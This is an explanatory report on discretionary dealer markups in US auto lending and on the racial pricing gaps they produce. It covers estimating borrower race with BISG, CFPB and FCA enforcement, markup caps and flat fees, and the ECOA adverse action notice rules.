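A regression that pools all the contracts shows a gap of 41 basis points, which disappears if the analyst controls for the dealer.

Baines and Courchane argue that the lender should not have to answer for the 41 points. Neither dealer treated any customer differently because of race, and a city dealer may have higher costs. The lender did not choose where people shop. It also sees only the contracts each dealer chooses to send it, and a dealer may send different kinds of buyers to different lenders. A gap in one lender's portfolio could therefore partly reflect how dealers divide buyers among lenders.

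One argument against controlling for the dealer is that the lender wrote the rules that let the city dealer charge a markup of 180 basis points and the other dealer 80, and it buys both dealers' contracts. The lender, unlike either dealer, can see the difference between them, and it could reduce the racial gap in markups without accusing anyone of discrimination. A cap of 100 basis points would lower the city dealer's markup to 100 and the gap in the lender's portfolio to about 8. Controlling for the dealer also assumes that differences between dealers have nothing to do with race, which would be wrong if the city dealer charges more because it expects Black customers to accept higher rates.

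The markup gap costs Black buyers money, and the lender is best placed to reduce it, so the lender can reasonably be expected to justify a policy that produces it. The gap is not evidence that anyone intended to discriminate. In 2014, the CFPB said that a markup gap across a lender's portfolio typically amounted to a pattern or practice of discrimination unless the lender's policy passed the effects test. Since July 2026, the CFPB's version of Regulation B has required proof of intent, which makes comparisons within a single dealership more important under that rule.

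Those comparisons are difficult because most dealers sell few contracts to any one lender. Baines and Courchane describe a common screen in which lenders test only dealers that sold them at least 30 contracts in a year, including 10 from minority buyers and 10 from others. Suppose a dealer barely meets these minimums, with 10 Black buyers and 20 white buyers, and individual markups typically differ from the average by about 80 basis points. The gap between the groups' average markups would have to exceed roughly 63 points to be statistically significant, three times the average gap that Lanning measured. The lender would need about 110 loans to each group for a 21-point gap to be significant, and even then a true gap of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time.

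Testing many dealers also produces false alarms. If a lender tests 1,000 dealers that all treat their customers equally, about 50 will fail a test at the usual 5 percent level by chance.

### How large the errors are

The best-known criticism of the CFPB's estimates is a 2014 study for AFSA by Baines and Courchane of the consulting firm Charles River Associates. They tested BISG on mortgages for which they knew the borrower's race. With an 80 percent cutoff, BISG correctly identified only 24 percent of Black borrowers, 50 percent of Asian borrowers and 59 percent of Hispanic borrowers, and 22 percent of the people it classified as Black were not Black. Adding up the probabilities instead overstated the number of Black borrowers by 41 percent, about twice the error in the CFPB's own test.

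In a comparison of mortgage rates with no controls, Black borrowers paid 14.1 basis points more than white borrowers when the gap was measured with actual race, and 26.4 points more when it was measured with BISG. For Hispanic borrowers, the gap was 19.0 points with actual race and 29.7 with BISG.

Baines and Courchane found raw markup gaps of 9 to 17 basis points in their 8.2 million car contracts. Adjusting for errors in BISG reduced the gaps to between 6 and 10 basis points, and controlling for the loan and the borrower reduced them slightly further, to between 6 and 9. Baines and Courchane estimated that the remaining gaps cost borrowers less than a dollar a month.

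Most of the reduction came from the BISG adjustment, which Baines and Courchane appear to have based on mortgage data. They report gaps of 6 to 10 points after the adjustment. Dividing the raw car-loan gaps by the factors by which BISG inflated the mortgage gaps gives a similar range, roughly 6 to 9 points.

Baines and Courchane's car contracts show little sign of the error BISG made with mortgages. BISG implied that about 1 million of the contracts, or 12.3 percent, belonged to Black borrowers, which is close to the Black share of recent dealer customers in the General Social Survey. If BISG had overstated the number by 41 percent, the true share would be below 9 percent. Baines and Courchane also point out that nearly 93,000 of the borrowers BISG counted as Black came from contracts where the estimated probability that the borrower was Black was below 10 percent. But in the CFPB's test,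 12 percent of Black applicants had probabilities that low.

Even if BISG gives the right number of borrowers in each racial group, its estimate of the markup gap may be wrong. Prices may depend on neighborhood as well as race, as in the example of the expensive dealers, and that could inflate BISG estimates of the gap for car loans, as it may have done for mortgages. A lender could check this in states such as North Carolina, where voter files record race, by matching its borrowers to the files and estimating the gap with both recorded race and BISG.

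Later studies have found errors in both directions:

- Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loan applications by Greenwald and others. Weighted averages with BISG showed an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, but the gap was 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from images.
- Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. Gaps based on estimated race were sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than those based on reported race.

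Newer methods try to correct these errors. The BIRDiE method, which McCartan and Robin Fisher helped develop, uses surnames to infer race and assumes that surnames do not affect the outcome once race, place and other known factors are held constant. In a test on North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. Sam Fisher and colleagues tested their own approach on partly simulated data built from 2023 mortgage records in Los Angeles. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for weighted averages that used standard BISG. Neither test involved dealer markups.

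Even recorded race is an imperfect standard. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Details Differences in HMDA Reporting on Race*, a CFPB working paper found that estimates matched the race lenders entered on mortgage applications more closely than the race applicants reported themselves. Lenders' staff may have guessed from the same clues BISG uses, in which case testing BISG against their entries would overstate its accuracy.

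### Regulators' use of the estimates since 2025

The CFPB used BISG in its examinations of auto lenders and in the settlements that followed. By 2014, it had examined lenders with more than 30 percent of the indirect market. It relied only on public data so that lenders could repeat its calculations, and it published its code.

In April 2025, the CFPB told its staff in a memo that it would not bring bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence and/or stray remarks". As quoted in America's Credit Unions' *The CFPB*, the memo limits fair lending cases to proven, intentional racial discrimination with identified victims. BISG cannot meet that standard by itself, because a 75 percent probability that a borrower is Black does not establish that the borrower is Black. Banking Dive noted that most fair lending cases lack direct evidence of intent. According to JD Supra's *CFPB’s 2024 fair lending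 report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight*, the agency closed all open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact.

The CFPB removed the references to disparate impact from its examination procedures in July 2026 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026), but its ECOA guide still tells examiners to use statistical analysis where appropriate in deciding what to examine, and to request data on loans other than mortgages. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026) has examiners ask whether a lender monitors pricing decisions by third parties, and whether it evaluates its models' performance for each protected group. An auto lender would usually need estimates of its borrowers' race to answer these questions for racial groups.

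The CFPB still follows the fair lending procedures it shares with other federal agencies, except for the parts on disparate impact. In 2014, it cited a passage in those procedures that lets examiners use a surrogate for race when comparing individual loan files. An examiner could therefore use surnames to select similar Black, Hispanic and white borrowers at one dealership, then read their files for signs of different treatment.

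Some insurance regulators are also moving toward these methods. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and New York's guidance on insurers' use of AI both contemplate estimating race when insurers have no record of it.

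## Limiting dealer discretion: caps, flat fees and recorded exceptions

A lender that finds a racial gap in its markups can lower its markup cap, or set the contract rate itself and pay dealers a flat fee. It can also ask dealers to charge everyone a standard markup and record their reasons for any discount, or check each dealer's contracts and act on any problems. Federal regulators pressed lenders to adopt such controls between 2013 and 2016, but most of that pressure has since ended.

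### The 2013 bulletin and the four orders

On March 21, 2013, the CFPB released a bulletin on dealer markup (numbered 2013-01 on its website and 2013-02 in early copies) and recommended that lenders limit markups, monitor their effects, or end dealers' discretion and pay them another way, such as a flat fee for each loan. The agency had no authority over most dealers, so it worked through the lenders that bought their contracts.

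The CFPB and the Justice Department then obtained consent orders, which are binding settlements, against four lenders. The orders totaled about $162 million, according to Carlton Fields' *CFPB and DOJ Continue Enforcement Orders Against Indirect Auto Lenders*.

| Lender | Date of order | Payment | Control on markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | December 2013 | $98 million, of which $80 million went to borrowers | Monitoring of dealers |
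| Honda | July 2015 | $24 million | Cap of 125 basis points up to 60 months, 100 beyond |
| Fifth Third | September 2015 | $18 million | Same caps as Honda |
| Toyota | February 2016 | Up to $21.9 million | Same caps as Honda |

The agencies objected that Toyota let dealers add up to 250 basis points to unsubsidized loans, and that minority borrowers paid more as a result, regardless of their credit. They did not accuse Toyota of intending to discriminate. Honda's order let it keep dealer markup, and F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine, reported that the CFPB praised Honda's new dealer pay plan. Honda had previously allowed 225 basis points on loans of up to five years and 200 on longer ones. It cut these limits to 125 and 100 and added a flat fee of 1 percent.

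Lenders took the later orders as a guide to what the CFPB would accept. *Reducing Your Compliance Hassles*, an article sponsored by EFG Companies, which sells service contracts through dealers, told lenders that adopting Toyota's caps would spare them the heavier monitoring in Ally's order.

Congress then voided the bulletin through a resolution that President Trump signed on May 21, 2018. The CFPB states on its page for *Indirect Auto Lending and Compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2013) that the bulletin has no force or effect. Under the Congressional Review Act, the CFPB may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. The resolution did not change ECOA or Regulation B, so lenders' legal duties stayed the same. The agency withdrew the bulletin on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The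 withdrawal had little legal effect, since the bulletin had been void for seven years, and it mattered far less than the 2026 amendments to Regulation B.

Toyota's order ended early, in 2018. EFG Companies' *Dealer Markup Is Back in Play* reported that Toyota planned to raise its cap to 200 basis points on loans of up to 72 months and 150 on loans of up to 84 months. Both planned caps were below the 250 basis points Toyota had allowed before the order. Levitin's 2020 account put typical caps at 200 to 250 basis points. There is little public information about current caps because they are set in private contracts between lenders and dealers.

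### Caps on markup

A cap removes the largest markups. On the $30,000 loan over 72 months at a 7 percent buy rate, a markup of 250 basis points costs the buyer about $2,650, and a markup of 100 basis points about $1,050. Toyota's order therefore lowered the maximum a dealer could add to the cost of such a loan by about $1,600.

Below the cap, managers can still charge similar buyers different amounts. Suppose a lender lowers its cap from 200 to 100 basis points. Of 100 white buyers, 40 will pay no markup, 30 will accept 100 points and 30 will accept 200 or more. Of 100 Black buyers, 20 will pay no markup, 30 will accept 100 points and 50 will accept 200 or more. Under the old cap, the average markup is 90 points for white buyers and 130 for Black buyers, a gap of 40. Under the new cap, the averages are 60 and 80, a gap of 20. The remaining gap exists because more Black buyers pay a markup,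 and no cap above zero can remove it. Ford's cap also narrowed its gap but did not close it.

The easiest way for a dealer to avoid a cap is to send the contract to a lender with a higher one. A markup cap also does not limit the price of the car or of extras such as service contracts, so a dealer can make up the lost income on those. EFG Companies advised lenders to compete in this way, by offering products that would raise the finance office's profit.

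Honda's cap and flat fee together reduce the reward for marking up a loan. For a dealer that keeps 66 percent of the markup and takes its share at signing, a two-point markup on the $30,000 loan earned about $1,134 before the change, compared with a small flat fee for no markup. Afterward, a one-point markup earns about $562 plus the 1 percent fee of $300, while no markup earns $300. The most a manager can gain by marking up the loan falls by roughly half.

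### Flat fees

With a flat fee, the lender sets the contract rate and the dealer cannot change it. BMO Harris Bank announced a fee of 3 percent of the amount financed, according to Auto Dealer Today. That would be $900 on a $30,000 loan. If the lender passes the cost on, the addition to the buyer's rate is the value of v that solves

n × (v ÷ 12) ÷ (1 − (1 + v ÷ 12)^−n) = 1.03

where n is the number of months. This gives about 0.98 percentage points on a 72-month loan and 1.17 on a 60-month loan, for every buyer.

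*Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto-Loan Market* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) examines three lenders that replaced dealer markups with a 3 percent fee in the mid-2010s. It compares them with five competitors that still allowed markups, using credit bureau records of about 181,000 loans in 13 counties from the ten weeks before and after each switch. At the three lenders, the standard deviation of interest rates fell from 0.97 to 0.54 percentage points among loans of similar size, length and credit score made in the same county on the same day. It barely changed at the competitors.

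The lenders also lost business among the buyers whose rates had fallen. The table shows the changes after the switch, in percentage points, with other loan characteristics held constant.

| Credit score | Interest rate | Lenders' market share |
|---|---|---|
| 600–650 | −0.22 | −1.3 |
| 651–700 | −0.28 | −1.7 |
| 701–750 | −0.16 | −1.7 |
| 751–800 | 0.00 | +0.1 |
| 801–850 | +0.08 | +1.4 |

The three lenders' overall market share fell from 17.1 to 16.2 percent, although a lender that cuts its price normally gains customers. Dealers had a say in the choice of lender, and they could earn more on buyers with weaker credit by sending them to a competitor that still allowed markups. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in ZIP codes with larger minority populations, where the three lenders' rates and market share both fell. Some buyers whom the policy could have helped therefore paid a markup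 at another lender. The data end ten weeks after the switch, too soon to show how competitors eventually responded.

BB&T had a similar difficulty with flat fees. It introduced them in July 2015 and, according to Auto Finance News, later became the first auto lender to drop them. A finance manager quoted in F&I and Showroom's *BB&T switching to flat fee compensation model* had told the bank the change would hurt its volume. Nissan's finance company had run into the same problem in 1992.

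Jiang and colleagues also simulated paying dealers a fixed dollar amount per loan. They estimate that this would have given the three lenders a market share 4.4 percent higher than under the 3 percent fee and left buyers better off. People with large loans tend to bargain harder, and a fixed payment adds less to their rate. It adds more to the rate on small loans, so people who buy cheaper cars would pay a higher rate. A $750 payment, for example, adds about 0.5 percentage points to the rate on a 72-month loan of $45,000 but 1.6 points on one of $15,000.

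Flat fees also leave the dealer free to choose the lender. If one lender offers the buyer 8 percent and pays the dealer $900, and another offers 8.5 percent and pays $1,200, the dealer has a reason to pick the more expensive loan. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) has argued that flat fees would not eliminate dealers' discretion over price.

### Standard markups and recorded exceptions

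NADA proposes instead that each dealer set a standard markup, perhaps 150 basis points, and add it to every buyer's rate. The manager may charge less only for a reason on a fixed list, and must record it. Accepted reasons include a competing offer, a rate subsidized by the carmaker, an incentive program for the dealer's employees and a documented need to reduce inventory. According to Auto Dealer Today, the program follows the Justice Department's 2007 settlement with Pacifico Ford, a Philadelphia dealership.

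The main benefit of recording exceptions is that someone can check the reasons for them. A dealer that charged two similar buyers different markups could produce the competing offer that explained the discount, or would have to admit that there was none. When a claim depends on intent, a reason written down at the time of sale is more useful than an explanation a manager gives years later.

Racial gaps in markup can remain even when a dealer records its exceptions honestly. Suppose the standard markup is 150 basis points. If 30 of a dealer's 100 white buyers qualify for a discount of 100 basis points and only 10 of its 100 Black buyers do, white buyers pay an average markup of 120 basis points and Black buyers 140, although the dealer applied the same list of exceptions to everyone. Discounts for competing offers also reach few buyers. *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation* (Grunewald, Lanning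 and colleagues, 2023) estimates that fewer than 3 percent of borrowers with good credit have a lender's approval before they go to the dealer.

A standard markup could also raise the average markup. In the loans Grunewald and colleagues studied, more than a fifth of buyers paid no markup, and many of them would pay more under a strict standard of 150 basis points. A dealer that wanted to protect its income could set the standard at the lender's cap.

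A manager can evade the program by inventing a reason for a discount, or by mentioning discounts only to some buyers. The dealer can make this harder by keeping a copy of the competing offer and having someone outside the finance office review exceptions. The review should also cover buyers who did not get a discount, because a file without an exception does not show whether the manager ignored a valid request. Auto Dealer Today warned that a dealer that followed the program might still face some liability.

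### Monitoring dealers and correcting the results

The lender can instead leave its markup policy alone and look for dealers whose minority customers pay more than similar white customers. It might warn such a dealer first, then lower its cap or stop buying its contracts. It can also repay borrowers. In the earlier example, the dealer's Black customers paid a markup of 160 basis points and its white customers paid 110. That difference costs a borrower about $530 on a $30,000 loan over 72 months, so repaying 40 Black customers with such loans would cost the lender about $21,000.

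Monitoring interferes least with dealers that treat buyers equally. But most dealers sell a lender too few contracts for the statistics to be reliable, even apart from the dispute over BISG, and a dealer under scrutiny can send its highest markups to another lender. A lender that finds a pattern also has notice of it, so monitoring without correction is riskier for the lender than doing both or, in purely legal terms, doing neither.

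### The dealers' case for discretion

Dealers say that discretion lets them give buyers a better deal. The clearest example is a buyer who has a competing offer, such as a credit union loan at 7.5 percent. If the buy rate is 7 percent, a dealer with discretion can add 40 basis points and offer 7.4 percent. With a 3 percent flat fee, the dealer's rate would be about 7.98 percent, and the buyer would take the credit union's loan. The dealer would lose the loan, and the buyer would pay only a tenth of a point more, or about $105 over 72 months on $30,000.

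The evidence suggests that discretion lowers the rate for some buyers, mostly those who already have good alternatives. When the three lenders ended it, rates rose slightly for people with credit scores above 800 and fell for people below 750. Grunewald and colleagues found that the quarter of buyers with the highest incomes paid an average markup of 1.08 percentage points, while the quarter with the lowest incomes paid 1.20. If dealers mainly used discretion to help people with little money, the lowest-income buyers should have paid the smaller markup.

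According to *Competition and Shrouded Attributes*, dealers offer buyers convenient one-stop shopping and lower search costs, but they also have considerable market power over the markup, even though lenders compete strongly with one another. A flat fee can pay dealers for this service without letting them vary the price from buyer to buyer.

A better argument is that banning markups could hurt subprime buyers. Jansen, Kruger and Maturana (2025), in *Dealer Financing in the Subprime Auto Market*, used records of individual sales and found that dealers lose money arranging subprime loans, because lenders buy the contracts at a discount and markups recover only part of it. Dealers lose the most on loans to buyers with the lowest credit scores and incomes. If lenders banned markups on these loans without replacing the income, dealers could turn away some buyers or charge them more for the car.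 This supports paying dealers adequately for arranging subprime loans, but it does not show that their pay has to depend on a rate the manager chooses.

### Simulating a ban on markups

Grunewald and colleagues estimated what would happen if all lenders stopped allowing markups at the same time. Their main data cover several million loans from several lenders, made between 2010 and 2014, and include each loan's buy rate, markup and dealer payment. The researchers kept only buyers with credit scores above 720, fewer than 1 percent of whom defaulted, so that differences in risk would not distort the results.

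Dealers marked up 78.5 percent of these loans. The average markup across all loans, including those with none, was 113 basis points. For buyers who kept to the payment schedule, the median markup cost $647, and a tenth paid $1,655 or more. The buyer's credit score and income, the loan, the car, the month and the lender together explained 38 percent of the variation in buy rates but only 7 percent of the variation in markups. Grunewald and colleagues conclude that managers set markups using what they learn in the showroom.

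Their model follows the sale in order. Dealers post car prices, and each buyer chooses a car and a dealer. Lenders then bid for the loan, and the lowest buy rate wins. The dealer and the buyer bargain over the contract rate, and the buyer can walk away and borrow elsewhere. The result of the bargaining is

r = ρ × θ + (1 − ρ) × (b − β ÷ (α × A))

Here r is the contract rate, b is the buy rate and θ is the rate the buyer expects to get elsewhere. The dealer's bargaining strength is ρ, between 0 and 1. A is the amount borrowed, and the lender pays the dealer a fixed sum β plus a share α of the markup. The estimates are about $100 for β and about 0.71 for α. All rates are total interest over the life of the loan, as a percentage of the amount borrowed.

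The last term is small enough to leave out here. If the buy rate is 8 percent and the dealer's strength is 0.3, which is close to what the study's averages imply, a buyer who expects to pay 20 percent elsewhere agrees to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 8, or 11.6 percent. A buyer with the same buy rate who expects to pay 12 percent elsewhere agrees to 9.2 percent.

Because the researchers observed r and b for each loan, they could calculate θ. On average, buyers bargained as if borrowing elsewhere would cost 20.6 percent, with 10.8 percent at the tenth percentile and 30.5 percent at the ninetieth. The average was about 25 percent higher than the researchers' estimate of the rate buyers would get if only two lenders competed for the loan. Many buyers seem to underestimate their alternatives. In a linked survey, 43 percent of borrowers thought all lenders offer about the same rates, and they paid about 47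 basis points more than others with similar loans.

In the simulated ban, lenders set the final rate and pay dealers a larger fixed sum, so that a dealer's average income per loan stays the same. Dealers have less reason to keep car prices high, because a larger loan no longer earns them a larger markup. But lenders raise their buy rates because they lose the revenue they earned from markups.

| | With markups | After the ban | Change |
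|---|---|---|---|
| Average car price | $24,308 | $24,249 | −$59 |
| Car price plus interest | $27,119 | $26,972 | −$147 |
| Loans arranged by dealers | 91.7% | 81.3% | −10.4 points |
| Consumer surplus, all buyers | $67.74 billion | $68.41 billion | +1.0% |
| Surplus, buyers with worse expected alternatives | $32.77 billion | $33.81 billion | +3.2% |
| Surplus, buyers with better expected alternatives | $34.97 billion | $34.60 billion | −1.1% |

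Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by about $670 million a year. The half of buyers with the worst expected alternatives gain about $1.04 billion, and the other half lose about $380 million. Lenders' profits fall by 7 percent and dealers' by about 1.5 percent.

The estimated transfer between buyers is more reliable than the estimated change in total surplus. If lenders kept the fixed payment near $100 instead of raising it, the ban would reduce total surplus, but buyers with poor alternatives would still gain relative to other buyers. The estimated total has also changed with the model. Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2020) found "large gains in consumer surplus" in an earlier version that assumed many buyers pay less attention to finance charges than to the price of the car. The 2023 version drops that assumption. It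 was still a working paper when *Dealer Financing in the Subprime Auto Market* cited it in 2025.

The researchers also simulated telling buyers what other lenders would offer while leaving markups in place. Interest charges fell, but dealers raised car prices by about $306. Consumer surplus rose by only 0.28 percent, or $190 million, less than a third of the benefit of the ban.

The simulation covers new cars and buyers with good credit, and it does not estimate how a ban would affect racial gaps. It also assumes that the whole market changes together, so dealers cannot respond as they did to the three lenders in the study by Jiang and colleagues. That response is the strongest reason to prefer a general rule to controls that each lender adopts alone.

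### Britain's ban

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates car finance, banned discretionary commission from January 28, 2021. The ban covers any payment from a lender to a dealer or other broker that depends even partly on an interest rate the broker sets or negotiates, according to Gowling WLG's *FCA bans motor finance models*. The FCA acted because the payments gave brokers a reason to charge customers more. It did not have to show discrimination, so it did not need to estimate anyone's race.

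Dealers can still earn commission. UHY's *The FCA ban on discretionary commission finance* explains that they must tell customers that it exists and how it affects what they pay, and state the amount if asked. The FCA left the industry to choose a replacement, and the trade has mostly discussed fixed commission and rates based on the customer's credit risk.

The FCA estimated in *Motor finance discretionary commission* that the ban would save customers about £165 million a year. There is little early evidence on whether it did. HR Owen, a luxury car dealer group, said in AM Online's *Fixed rate finance model makes franchised car retailers transparent and fair* that neither its finance income nor the share of customers using its finance had changed much. If that were true across the market, customers as a group would have saved little, although the rates they paid could still have become more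 equal.

The FCA's later work on compensation gives a better idea of what discretionary commission cost. The Supreme Court ruled on three linked cases about undisclosed commission in August 2025, and the FCA (2026) then set up a scheme for agreements made between April 2007 and November 2024. It covers undisclosed discretionary commission, very high commission and some exclusive ties between lenders and dealers. The FCA counted 12.1 million eligible agreements, with average compensation of £829 per agreement. It expected firms to pay about £7.5 billion in total, assuming that 75 percent of eligible customers took part.

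To set the payments, the FCA compared interest rates on loans with discretionary commission and loans with flat fees. For 2017 to 2021, it estimated that the average loss was equivalent to 17 percent of the borrower's rate, or 1.7 percentage points on a 10 percent loan. It used 21 percent for agreements before April 2014, partly because the more harmful forms of commission were more common then. Because the FCA did not compare the same borrowers before and after the ban, some of the difference in rates may reflect differences between the borrowers who got each kind of loan.

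Three lenders and a consumer group have challenged the scheme, and a tribunal suspended parts of it in July 2026. As of November 2026, firms did not have to calculate or pay compensation (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). The hearing will run from February 16 to March 3, 2027. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin later that year. The ban on new discretionary commission stays in force whatever the tribunal decides about the old agreements.

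## When a notice of adverse action is due and who must send it

The main US notice rules protect buyers who do not get the credit they asked for, while Britain requires dealers to disclose their commission. In 1976 Congress amended ECOA to require creditors to explain a refusal, and that duty was still in force in December 2026. A Senate report at the time gave two reasons for it: creditors who have to explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants can correct an error or learn what to improve.

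### What counts as adverse action

Under Regulation B, a creditor takes adverse action when it refuses to grant credit in substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant requested. The refusal does not count as adverse action if the creditor makes a counteroffer of a different amount or different terms and the applicant expressly accepts or uses that credit. Ending an existing loan or making its terms worse is also adverse action, unless the borrower agreed to the change or had defaulted.

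A creditor does not take adverse action by refusing a type of credit it does not offer, so a lender that finances only cars owes no notice to someone who wants a boat loan. But under the CFPB commentary, if a car lender refuses because it does not offer the interest rate, loan length or down payment the buyer asked for, that is adverse action unless the buyer accepts a counteroffer.

Whether a credit decision counts as adverse action depends on what the buyer requested. Car-loan applications often name an amount but no interest rate. In those cases, a high rate is usually not adverse action, because the buyer didn't request a lower one.

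The CFPB's 2026 amendments did not change these rules. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notice section, § 1002.9, among the unchanged parts. The Federal Reserve version of the regulation, which covers most dealers, has the same definition of adverse action. The lawsuit that Rouzer describes challenges three changes unrelated to notice, so a ruling against the 2026 rule would not change the notice duties either.

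### Deadlines and contents

According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant whether it has approved the loan, refused it or made a counteroffer. An application is complete once the creditor has everything it normally considers, including the credit report. If the applicant has left something out, such as proof of income, the creditor can request it in writing and set a reasonable deadline. The creditor has no further obligation if the applicant does not reply.

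If an applicant does not accept a counteroffer, the creditor has 90 days from the counteroffer to send an adverse action notice. It can avoid sending a second letter by including the notice with the counteroffer. It does not have to keep the offer open for 90 days.

The notice must be in writing, except that a creditor with no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give it orally. It must state the action taken, the creditor's name and address, the federal ban on credit discrimination, and the agency that enforces the ban against that creditor. The creditor must also either give its specific reasons, which may be hard to derive from a complex model, or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant who is told only how to get the reasons has 60 days to ask for them, and the creditor then has 30 days to answer.

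The second option can make the reasons useless to a car buyer. If a lender refuses credit on the 30th day, the buyer asks for the reasons 60 days later, and the lender takes another 30 days to reply, the reasons arrive 120 days after the application. By then, a buyer who needed a car to get to work has probably taken a more expensive loan, even if an error in the credit report caused the refusal.

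### One application, five lenders

Suppose a buyer applies to borrow $30,000 over 72 months at no more than 8 percent, and the dealer sends the application to five lenders. Lenders A, B and C refuse. Lender D offers 10 percent. Lender E approves the loan at a buy rate of 7 percent, and the dealer adds one percentage point to reach the buyer's 8 percent limit.

The multiple-creditor rule, § 1002.9(g), covers applications that someone submits to several creditors on the applicant's behalf. If the applicant accepts credit from one of them, the others do not have to send a notice. If the applicant accepts none, every creditor that took adverse action must send a notice.

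| Lender's answer | Buyer signs at 8% with lender E | Buyer leaves without a loan |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C refuse | No notice due | Each owes a notice within 30 days of the complete application |
| D offers 10% | No notice due | D owes a notice within 90 days of the counteroffer, unless it already sent a combined one |
| E approves | No adverse action | No adverse action |

If the buyer takes lender D's loan instead, D has not taken adverse action because the buyer accepted its counteroffer. A, B and C do not have to send notices because the buyer accepted credit from one of the five lenders.

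When the buyer leaves without a loan, lender D's reply to the dealer is not enough to notify the buyer. A lender notifies an applicant by mailing or delivering a notice or by telling the applicant directly, and the dealer may never have mentioned D's 10 percent offer. D can ask the dealer to pass the offer on, or can send the buyer its own letter combining the counteroffer and the adverse action notice. Lender E must also tell the buyer that it approved the application, but if everyone expected the buyer to ask about the result and the buyer has not done so within 30 days, E can treat the application as withdrawn.

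A buyer who expressly withdraws the application loses the right to a notice. Walking out of the showroom is not an express withdrawal, and by then the lenders' software has usually returned a decision.

If all five lenders refuse, all five owe a notice, but one of them or the dealer can send a single notice for the group. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, that notice must give each lender's name and address and either explain how to get the reasons or show which reasons belong to which lender. A lender that relies on the dealer to send the notice is not liable for the dealer's mistake if the lender supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. According to F&I and Showroom, dealers have tended to rely on the lenders to send notices instead.

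The multiple-creditor rule spares buyers letters about loans they no longer want, but it also means they may not learn that a lender refused them. If lender A's model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar credit, Regulation B does not require A to explain its decision to those who found a loan elsewhere, even at a much higher rate. Lender A must still keep records of those applications for 25 months, so a regulator could find a pattern that the buyers could not see.

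### The dealer that never submits the application

Under the multiple-creditor rule, a refused buyer receives notice from the lenders, but a buyer whose application never reached a lender receives none. The leading case on that situation is the Seventh Circuit's *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile Inc* (2004).

Gateway, a car dealer, mailed Tonja Treadway an offer that described her as "pre-approved" for financing. It had bought her name from a list of people who had recently filed for bankruptcy. Gateway then obtained her credit report, decided that no lender would accept her, and did not send her application to any. It did not tell her this. By Treadway's account, the dealer said a bank would finance a new car if she found a cosigner. Her godmother signed the papers without reading them and turned out to be the car's sole buyer. They stopped paying after the first installment, and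 the car was repossessed.

Gateway argued that a business that cannot grant credit cannot deny it. The court answered that judges regularly deny motions they have no power to grant. It added that the result was the same as if a lender had refused Treadway, because someone had read her credit report, found her credit inadequate and stopped the process, so she got no loan. The court also worried that without a notice duty, dealers could throw away every minority applicant's credit report and "none would be the wiser."

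The court also had to decide whether Gateway was a creditor under the notice rules. A dealer that only forwards applications is a creditor under the discrimination rules but does not have to send notices. But Gateway regularly decided not to submit applications, and it reworked deals to satisfy lenders by asking for larger down payments, cosigners or lower car prices. It also set contract rates above the rates lenders required. The court thought that regularly deciding not to submit applications would probably have been enough on its own to make Gateway a creditor under the notice rules.

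The court reasoned that if a dealer sends the application to at least one lender, that lender makes the credit decision and can send the notice. Under the decision, even a dealer that illegally sends Black buyers' applications only to subprime lenders does not owe those buyers a notice about the lenders it skipped.

*Treadway* is binding only on federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Its reasoning should persuade other courts, because it would be odd for a buyer to get an explanation when a lender reads the credit report and refuses, but not when the dealer does.

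### The buyer who is called back

A yo-yo sale starts with a spot delivery, in which the buyer drives home before the financing is settled. A column in F&I and Showroom warned dealers that failed spot deliveries raise particular notice problems, especially with customers who have weaker credit.

Suppose a buyer signs a contract at 9 percent on Saturday, every lender refuses to buy it, and on Wednesday the dealer asks for the car back. If the buyer returns the car and leaves without a loan, each lender that refused must send a notice. The dealer probably must send one too, because it was the first creditor on the contract and is canceling that credit. ECOA defines adverse action to include revoking credit, and Regulation B includes ending an account, a term that covers any extension of credit. The dealer's notice would be due within 30 days.

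The dealer could reply that it never extended credit, because the sale was conditional on financing, and that the lenders made the decision to refuse. That defense is better if the contract clearly stated the condition, and weak if the dealer signed an unconditional contract and later changed its mind.

If the buyer agrees to a new contract at 12 percent, Regulation B probably requires no notice from anyone, because the buyer has accepted a counteroffer or agreed to the change in terms. The F&I and Showroom list of court cases includes *Harper v. Lindsay Chevrolet Oldsmobile*, a 2002 Virginia case in which a customer accepted a dealer's counteroffer.

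This is a serious weakness, because the buyer has only the dealer's word that the first loan fell through. A notice would name the lender that refused, so the buyer could call that lender to check. Buyers who give in and pay the higher rate most need this information and are the least likely to get it.

### Notices about credit reports

As of December 2026, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law on credit reports, separately requires a creditor to notify the consumer of any adverse action based even partly on a credit report. The creditor must also disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

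These factors do not replace the reasons ECOA requires. Suppose a lender refuses a buyer because of a high loan-to-value ratio and a short credit history, and large card balances and a late payment lowered the buyer's credit score. The lender has to give the buyer both sets of information, which it can do in one letter.

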